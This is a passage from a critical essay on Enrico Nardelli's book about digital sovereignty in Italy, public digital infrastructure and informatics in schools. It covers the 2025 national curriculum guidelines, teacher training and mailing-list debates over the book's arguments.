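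Some failures come from within government rather than from suppliers, as Nardelli knows from experience. In the early 2000s he contributed to Italy's electronic identity card, which the interior ministry backed. As he remembers it, another ministry promoted a rival card for public services. Both cards were technically advanced, but one reflected a centralist view of the state and the other a federalist view. More in-house technicians wouldn't have prevented the dispute, which he estimates delayed the country by at least 15 years.

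### Why small firms stay away

Nardelli's second Italian case is the country's tiny companies, which make up most of its firms. He thinks many of their owners understand rather well what digital technology could do for them, although critics often say they don't. These companies survive by being quick and flexible, and a rigid computer system would be "molasses" that soon put them out of business. They need software that technicians keep adapting to the firm, which they can't get by buying a finished product.

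Nardelli cites no survey of owners' reasons for not using more technology, and the obvious statistics wouldn't settle the matter. If large firms use more technology than small ones, the cause could be rigid software, but it could also be money, or that a firm with five employees has less to coordinate. Istat, Italy's national statistics office, surveys firms' use of technology every year, but only those with at least ten employees, which leaves out the smallest firms he has in mind. Even the answer "we lack the skills" would be ambiguous, because Nardelli's critics would take it as a sign of backwardness, while he would take it as a sign that nobody is available to adapt the software.

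A better test would compare small firms that have a programmer at hand with similar firms that don't. If rigidity is the obstacle, those with a programmer should use far more digital technology, including tools made or altered for them. Nardelli also blames a "cultural deficiency" in Italian business, so he doesn't think caution explains everything.

AI may be changing the owners' calculation by making custom software cheaper. In *The big illusion is over*, Nardelli (2026) cites Stanford studies in which AI tools raised developers' productivity by 10% to 20% on average, with the largest gains on new and simple projects. A small firm's own ordering or stock program is usually both new and simple. Nardelli warns that maintaining AI-written code could become "explosive" over the years, but concedes that no results on this exist yet. His figures also describe tools much weaker than those of late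 2026. Gastaldi and Rangone (2025) see a role for Italian technology companies and startups, which could "translate" AI tools to suit local businesses. This is close to what Nardelli recommends, except that the expertise would come from outside the firm.

### A new IRI

Nardelli wants the state to control citizens' data and the main digital infrastructure, employ its own technicians, and follow a plan that outlasts any single parliament. His model is IRI, the state holding company that helped build Italy's industry after the Second World War. He recalls that other Europeans admired its mix of public and private capital as a "third way" between the market and nationalisation.

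IRI's full history is less encouraging. The Fascist government created it in 1933 to rescue failing banks and the companies they owned. It later built motorways and ran telephones and steelworks, but it also became a source of party patronage and heavy losses, and the state wound it up in 2000. Anyone who wants a digital version has to explain how it would build useful infrastructure without becoming a source of patronage, and Nardelli's call for politicians of good will is a weak safeguard.

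Two years before the book, Nardelli (2020) made a much more concrete proposal in *A Public Digital Infrastructure for Schools and Universities*. He proposed a public cloud run by GARR, the consortium that provides the network for Italian universities and research institutes, with open-source programs for video calls, teaching and file storage. For schools he estimated €3.5 million a year, with €2 million for hardware and running costs and €1.5 million for about 30 staff. That would give each of 300,000 classrooms 40 gigabytes of storage for less than €12 per classroom. The full system would probably cost around €100 million.

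The estimate covers the servers and the people who keep them running. Nardelli says that schools would also need people to manage the applications and help teachers use them, but he leaves their pay to separate funds. By his own theory of maintenance, most of the cost should lie in this work. Still, he fairly points out that spending on a public system leaves equipment and trained staff behind, unlike rent paid to a supplier, which leaves nothing.

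Scale is a bigger problem for more ambitious projects. In the 2021 exchange, Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, noted that Google Cloud had lost $5.6 billion in 2020, roughly fifty times Nardelli's whole budget. He argued that private companies can borrow to invest, counting on the value the investment will create, but the state isn't allowed to. Stefano Quintarelli replied that the Italian state already has plenty of debt, and that Google covers such losses with monopoly profits from elsewhere. On these numbers, a cloud for schools looks affordable but a general rival to Google doesn't. Attardi still called for a national public company to design and build a cloud platform in *Chi gestisce la nuvola?* (2021).

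Governments have since moved in this direction. In *The Italian Cloud Strategy* (2021), the government's department for digital transformation set out how public offices should adopt cloud services. The plan includes a National Strategic Hub that runs independently of non-EU providers, according to *Italy's Cloud Strategy* (Digital Watch). *L'Ue cerca la sovranità digitale* (Ceci, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the European Commission was about to present a package on digital sovereignty after three postponements. Nardelli recalls that many people dismissed the subject as "populist" or "sovereigntist" when he raised it in 2019.

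Nardelli also wants automation to be "respectful and trustworthy". It should save people time, protect them from intrusion and help communities support one another. A state system could fail at all three, so public ownership is at most a means to these ends.

### Politicians and technicians

Nardelli rejects the idea of putting experts in charge of a plan like this. He writes that those who present technicians as "priests of impartiality" have always wanted to stop the people from controlling the government. Software isn't neutral, because somebody has to choose what to record and which rules to apply. Technicians can explain the options and their likely effects, but politicians have to choose and answer for the result.

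Nardelli often quotes Evgeny Morozov's claim that a mass party that neglects its responsibility for the digital world neglects the future of democracy. He attributes the passage to *I signori del silicio* in his Italian posts, but to another Morozov book, *To Save Everything, Click Here*, in the English version of his 2019 article.

Nardelli's wish for a long-term plan is hard to reconcile with this. When a list member asked in 2021 why digital policy had to be bipartisan, he answered that a new government may have legitimate reasons to prefer a different design, but that changing course every few years wastes time. But if all the parties agree on the plan in advance, voters can't reject it at an election. He could limit the agreement to things that are costly to change, such as the format of an identity card, and let the parties disagree about how the system is used. He may mean this when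 he proposes a few "fundamental guidelines", but he doesn't say what they would be.

### Surveillance, trade and legitimate uses

A state can control its citizens' data without giving the citizens control. Giovanni Biscuolo raised this with Nardelli in the same exchange, arguing that global surveillance by governments is as dangerous to democracy as the trade in personal data. Nardelli replied that public institutions have a right and a duty to exercise some control within the law. He distinguished police watching the street from a car that records its owner's movements and conversations for profit. Biscuolo accepted targeted surveillance supervised by judges, but said that mass surveillance respects no legal limits. Nardelli thought they didn't need to agree entirely, as long as every citizen learned to defend their privacy.

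This answer relies on the law holding, and Biscuolo objects that it often doesn't. In April 2025 Quintarelli recalled on the Nexa list that, when he worked in Rome, somebody had wanted to put all data on all citizens into a single public "data lake". Another member, Federico Guerrini, looking at events in the United States, asked whether technical barriers could keep such data apart when legal ones failed. Paolo Benanti, a theologian who writes on AI ethics, warns of a "monitoring state" that has both the technical capacity to combine data and the political will to control. Nardelli's favourite remedy, more public infrastructure, would increase that capacity unless its designers kept the data in separate places. The federated design he proposed for GARR, in which each institution could run its own part, would be a reasonable start.

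Companies and states are not always rivals. Crespi, Guarascio and Reljic (2026), in *Technological Sovereignity, Big Tech and the Military-Digital complex*, reassess technological sovereignty in light of the close ties between large American and Chinese technology companies and their countries' armed forces. These ties strengthen Nardelli's case against depending on foreign suppliers, but weaken his contrast between a company that pursues profit and a state that protects the public.

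The second objection is economic. In 2019 Nardelli quoted with approval an Indian draft policy that treated a nation's data as a collective asset over which its people have a sovereign right. He acknowledged that international think tanks called this protectionism and considered it harmful to trade and growth. He replied that countries protect their natural resources, so they should be able to protect their digital ones. But data, unlike oil, can be sent abroad and still remain in the country. Rules that keep data at home may also require a foreign company to build or rent storage in each country, and customers may pay for it. Nardelli does not say in the article how much extra cost would be worth accepting.

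Local storage isn't necessarily safer, either. *National Cloud Temptations* (2020), a critique of an earlier Italian plan, warned against domestic solutions that protect data less well than existing services. Nardelli's best reply, in the 2020 proposal, is that a country without its own systems and skills becomes less and less able to choose its own path. That is an argument for spending money on independence, much as countries do on armies, and it would be more persuasive with an estimate of the cost.

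The third objection concerns the digital double. If personal data are part of the person, selling them looks as wrong as selling a finger. Yet a hospital has to share test results with a specialist, a tax office has to know people's incomes, and researchers learn which drugs are dangerous by comparing thousands of patients' records. Nardelli surely doesn't want to forbid any of this. He asks whether people are a commodity, but gives no rule for telling acceptable uses of data from unacceptable ones. His amendment to article 2 would establish that rights and duties apply online, but leave judges to work out what that means in such cases.

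## Informatics in schools and the book's reception

Nardelli wants citizens to control data and digital systems through politics, which they can hardly do without understanding computers. He therefore emphasizes schools, and thinks every child should study informatics from the first years of primary school.

### Driving lessons for an industrial country

In his slides for Sicilian schools, Nardelli bases his case for teaching informatics on how the curriculum has grown over the centuries. Schools began with reading, writing and arithmetic. They then added history, geography and literature to prepare citizens for society, and later physics, biology and chemistry to prepare them for industrial society. Digital society runs on a different kind of machine, so he wants schools to add informatics, the science behind it. He quotes the computer scientist George Forsythe, who in 1968 ranked informatics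 third among the mental tools that serve people for life, after language and mathematics.

In a May 2023 article, Nardelli accuses European governments of teaching the wrong thing for decades. In the 1990s they promoted the European Computer Driving Licence, a certificate in using a computer. He compares this to trying to industrialise a nineteenth-century country by teaching everyone to drive. In the 2000s the European Union added "digital competence" to its list of key competences, but again meant mostly skills in operating the technology. "Digital education" came next, meaning lessons given through digital platforms, which he argues do not teach pupils how the technology works. He adds that a teacher can switch textbook publishers fairly easily, but a school that has built its lessons on one company's platform may find it very hard to leave.

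Sorting a list of names shows how digital skills, coding and informatics differ. A pupil with digital skills can sort the list in a spreadsheet by clicking a button. One who has learned coding can write a program that sorts it. One who has studied informatics can also explain why some sorting methods take far longer than others on a long list, and why a simple program may put "Zoe" before "anna". The program compares the numbers that stand for the letters, and in the usual code every capital has a lower number than any lowercase letter.

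Nardelli's slides list the principles of informatics as data, algorithms, automata, programs and coordination. They also contrast informatics with mathematics, where a solution is a formula that defines the answer. In informatics, the solution is a process that a machine can carry out to compute the answer. For example, the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is defined as the largest number that divides both. To compute it, we divide 48 by 18, which leaves a remainder of 12, then 18 by 12, which leaves 6, then 12 by 6, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 6. Euclid described this method more than two thousand years ago, so the border between the two subjects is less sharp than the slide suggests.

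Coding is part of informatics, but Nardelli doesn't think it can replace the rest. In the Nexa mailing-list thread *cose che ogni insegnante... Eccone una da Mantellini* (September 2025), he complained about columnists and politicians who believe that a bit of coding, or of writing prompts for generative AI, is enough. He wrote that the concepts of informatics have been stable for almost a century, but that pupils need time to absorb them, probably the ten years of compulsory schooling they already spend on mathematics and the sciences. AI tools that write programs strengthen this part of his case, because they make typing out code less valuable, but somebody still has to decide what the program should do and judge whether it does it.

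The comparison with industry is weaker as an argument for teaching everybody. An industrial country needs engineers who know physics, but most people drive without remembering any thermodynamics. Nardelli's answer is to imagine training engineers in a country where nobody studies mathematics at school, which is a good argument about the supply of specialists. For everyone else, he appeals to citizenship, arguing that people who don't know how the machines work will take them for magic and judge poorly what others do with them. He writes that teaching informatics "works", but offers no measurements of what pupils who studied it understand or do differently as adults.

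The publisher's description of *La rivoluzione informatica* mentions an "operational proposal" for a dedicated curriculum but does not list its topics or the years in which pupils would study them. The principles on Nardelli's slides give a fair idea of what he considers essential, but they are not a syllabus.

### A campaign older than the book

Nardelli had been campaigning for informatics in schools for years when the book came out. He coordinates Programma il Futuro, a project under the patronage of the education ministry that has offered schools an introduction to informatics since 2014. By November 2022, people had downloaded its guides to digital citizenship 135,000 times and viewed its videos 400,000 times. The project reached many schools, but these figures don't measure how much pupils learned.

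At the European level, he worked through scientific associations and helped create Informatics for All, a coalition that promotes informatics in schools. The European Commission's Digital Education Action Plan for 2021–27 already called for good informatics teaching at every level of education. In *Digital Competences*, an article of October 2022, Nardelli (2022) complained that Italy's new plan for digital skills barely mentioned the EU plan, and that none of its actions for schools involved teaching informatics. The one exception he found was a plan by the Puglia region to fund informatics courses for pensioners. The article also announced a report on informatics in European schools by Eurydice, the EU's network on national education systems. Nardelli had contributed to the report as a scientific expert.

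In April 2023 the Commission went further, proposing that all pupils be introduced to the core elements of informatics from the start of compulsory education and that governments recruit and train specialised teachers. It also asked governments to consider making informatics a separate subject with its own hours and assessment. In an accompanying document, Commission staff admitted that most European school systems had fallen behind by concentrating on digital literacy and digital teaching. Nardelli recalls in his series for IRPA that the Council of the European Union adopted a recommendation in November 2023. The recommendation isn't binding on member states, because education remains a national responsibility.

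### The national guidelines of 2025

Italy followed with new national guidelines for nursery, primary and lower secondary schools, which replace those of 2012. The ministry published a draft in March 2025 and a revised version in July. Nardelli sat on the sub-commission for mathematics, science and technology that helped to write them, so his praise for the text is not independent.

The guidelines put the more conceptual part of informatics into mathematics and the more technological part into technology. Lonati (2025) quotes their distinction between digital and informatics competences in *Algoritmi, dati, programmi*. Digital competence means using devices effectively, safely and with awareness, while informatics competence means understanding how "agents" can process data automatically by mechanically carrying out procedures that humans devised. This definition of informatics competence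 is close to Nardelli's definition of the discipline.

It describes a payroll program very well but is harder to apply to a language model. People devised the procedure that trains the model, but nobody wrote down the rules by which the trained model picks its next word. Since the guidelines also include an introduction to AI, teachers will have to explain that difference, which will require some statistics as well as algorithms.

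The section on technology also reflects Nardelli's politics. It says pupils should learn how collecting large amounts of data affects society, and warns against systems that become tools of "exclusion or oppression". It treats as a fundamental principle that human beings should keep control of decisions based on computer systems when these may significantly affect people. This principle is almost identical to the version of his rule about human decisions that Nardelli was using in 2025.

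Italy's Council of State (Consiglio di Stato, 2025), which advises the government on draft regulations, gave a favourable opinion in November 2025, but with many reservations. It feared that a curriculum meant to help pupils cope with the digital transition would lead them to accept the transition's present form as inevitable. It wanted schools to present the transition as a problem with several possible solutions. Nardelli replied by quoting the text's passages on exclusion, oppression and human control. These show that the text isn't uncritical, but they mostly concern the risks of digital systems and how to use them well. The Council was also asking whether pupils would learn that society could choose a different path, a question Nardelli also cares about.

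The Council also called the automatic processing of information "a mere tool" that makes traditional knowledge even more necessary, because people have to be able to check the results. Nardelli's article doesn't respond to this. He could accept much of it, since he has made a similar point about ChatGPT, but add that checking a result also requires some idea of how the machine reached it.

The minister adopted the guidelines by decree no. 221 of 9 December 2025, which was published in the official gazette on 27 January 2026. A school's notice, *ATTUAZIONE INDICAZIONI NAZIONALI*, gives 11 February 2026 as the date the decree came into force. In its *Nota MIM prot. n. 1312 del 12.03.2026* (2026), the Ministero dell'istruzione e del merito tells head teachers how to phase the guidelines in. Nursery schools apply them in full from the school year 2026/27. Primary and lower secondary schools start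 with their first-year classes that year and add one class level each year, so the 2012 guidelines no longer apply in lower secondary schools from 2028/29 and in primary schools from 2030/31.

Under this schedule, children who entered lower secondary school in 2026 may never have studied the informatics that the guidelines now assign to primary school, and the ministry tells their teachers to spread that material over the next three years. The same will be true of every intake up to 2030. The first children to study informatics throughout both schools started primary school in 2026 and will finish lower secondary school in 2034. The decree sets no teaching hours for informatics, so teachers have to fit it into mathematics and technology. Italy has accepted the Commission's case for teaching informatics early but has not made it a separate subject.

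Upper secondary schools have their own guidelines. In May 2026 the Italian Mathematical Union (UMI) suggested how the guidelines for the *licei*, the more academic of these schools, could make the links between mathematics and informatics more explicit. UMI's *Proposta di esplicitazione delle connessioni tra Matematica e Informatica nelle Indicazioni Nazionali* (2026) names activities central to both subjects, such as formulating algorithms, representing data and discussing whether a solution is correct.

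None of this shows that *La rivoluzione informatica* changed Italian policy. Programma il Futuro and the European action plan both predate the book, and many people and organisations took part in the campaign. Nardelli thanks colleagues in CINI and Informatics for All, as well as the minister. His seat on the sub-commission let him influence the guidelines much more directly than a book could.

### Teachers who never studied it

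Nardelli titled his article on the Council's opinion "Informatics in schools: we're there ... almost". The "almost" refers to teachers. A primary teacher who isn't a mathematician has still studied mathematics for thirteen years at school, but he writes that no serving teacher has ever studied informatics, apart from a small group in specialised upper secondary courses. Simon Peyton Jones, who led the introduction of computing in English schools, warned a conference in Rome in 2023 that adding the subject without well-prepared teachers could do harm.

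Teachers had similar worries. UMI's *Documento finale* (2025) on the draft guidelines reports many calls for serious training, which it links mainly to strong concerns about the informatics part. The rest of the mathematics content had changed little.

England made computing compulsory in 2014, but for several years schools largely did not put the curriculum into practice. In November 2018 the government set aside £82 million over four years for training, which led to a national centre for computing education in 2019. The programme reached 30,000 teachers in its first two years. In 2022 Nardelli used these figures to mock the Italian plan, which aimed to give 650,000 teachers and other school staff new digital skills by December 2024. He guessed that England would reach 100,000 to 200,000 teachers by the end of 2022. His guess was generous. At a steady pace the programme would have reached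 about 60,000, which makes the Italian target look even less realistic.

The English example is good evidence that a curriculum achieves little without trained teachers, though it does not show what children gain from good teaching. It suggests that Italy will start slowly. Many of the first pupils will learn informatics from teachers who are still learning it themselves. The ministry has promised training during 2025/26 and 2026/27. Nardelli expects the change to take at least ten years and wants all parties to support it for that long.

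### Who has responded to the book

The clearest sign of outside interest in the book is that the Nexa Center for Internet and Society invited Nardelli to present it in its monthly series at the Politecnico di Torino, which he did on 12 April 2023. Guests usually discuss their work with the centre's directors and fellows and the audience. The announcement calls for "mass education" in informatics and lists the book as suggested reading alongside works by Glenn Greenwald, Evgeny Morozov and Cory Doctorow. The invitation shows that a serious research centre thought the book merited a two-hour session, but the announcement gives no evidence of how the audience received it.

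IRPA's decision to host a long series of posts based on the book is similar evidence. It brought Nardelli's ideas to scholars of public administration, who are useful readers for someone who wants to reform ministries. But Nardelli wrote the posts himself, as well as the articles that mention the book in Key4Biz in October 2022 and StartMAG in May 2023. These writings show how energetically he promoted the book, not how others received it.

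A search found no independent reviews of the book, though some may exist. Whether other scholars cite it or lecturers assign it is also unknown. For now, the best evidence of how readers respond to Nardelli's ideas comes from the Nexa mailing list, where people mostly argued with his posts and messages.

Some members were enthusiastic. Giovanni Biscuolo, who had disagreed with Nardelli about state surveillance in 2021, urged other members to study Nardelli's definition of informatics and wished for an e-book of the IRPA series. Another member, a philosophy graduate who works in computational linguistics, imagined an extraterrestrial visitor who would notice that informatics dominates the world and wonder why humans teach their children so little of it.

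### The argument of September 2025

The discussion began when Marco Fioretti, who was collecting material for teachers, quoted the blogger Massimo Mantellini. Mantellini thinks digital education fails because technology changes much faster than social habits can. Nardelli answered that digital education fails because it is the wrong subject, and that schools should teach informatics instead.

A member named Alfredo then asked what the social use of this would be, and said he would rather teach the basics of economics and law. He saw an enormous distance between how a computer works and how people use it, and another between both of these and the power of the new technology companies. Nardelli parodied the objection by asking why schools teach physics, given the distance between how an aeroplane flies and how people use it.

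The parody shows that a subject can be worth teaching even if it is far from everyday use. But it also supports part of Alfredo's point, because physics explains why an aeroplane stays up and nobody expects it to explain why a few airlines dominate a route.

Alfredo put his objection more sharply in the next thread, *l'utilità sociale dell'informatica* (2025). He wrote that knowing how informatics works helps very little in understanding how representations work in relation to reality. He asked how he would know how to trick the Go program AlphaGo, even if he knew how it worked.

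Nardelli agreed that when people use a representation, its relation to the outside world is what matters. He still thought pupils needed informatics so that they would not project their own understanding onto machines or even think them incapable of error. He also thought schools must keep teaching history, philosophy, literature, art and music, because the humanities and social sciences deal with how people use representations among themselves. The humanities teach how we use, or decide to use, the mechanisms that the sciences explain.

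Alfredo was not persuaded. He wrote that teaching informatics would be like teaching people to think, and that the field was still too messy and moved too fast to be a useful school subject. He added that the person who arranges the data well is usually the one who knows the problem, not the good computer scientist. Nardelli answered that Alfredo was confusing the discipline, whose concepts are stable, with the technologies built on it. He called the exchange a dialogue of the deaf, took the blame for not explaining himself clearly, and left the discussion.

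Nardelli is right about speed. The little four-instruction computer from his IRPA series would have made sense in 1950 and still does. He answers only part of the objection about representations. A pupil who knows that machines don't understand has a good reason to distrust them in general, but still can't tell which result is wrong. For example, knowing about algorithms wouldn't have told the parole researchers how the board scheduled its cases.

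Nardelli's division of labour between sciences and humanities doesn't help much here, because a program's relation to reality comes up while pupils are writing it. Suppose a class writes a program that counts late arrivals from the school register. The pupils have to decide whether someone whose bus broke down was late. If the register has only a column for "late", their program can't distinguish that pupil from one who overslept. They can learn this better by building the program in an informatics lesson than by hearing about it in philosophy. Nardelli himself says in his slides that turning reality into data is a human activity, open to prejudice and ignorance. He could have told Alfredo that good informatics teaching includes what Alfredo found missing.

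Alfredo had asked for economics and law, but Nardelli didn't name them among the subjects to keep. Nardelli's own account of digital power depends on both. A pupil who wonders why a farmer can't repair a tractor needs some informatics to understand how the software blocks the repair, some law to understand why the company is allowed to do this, and some economics to understand what the company gains.
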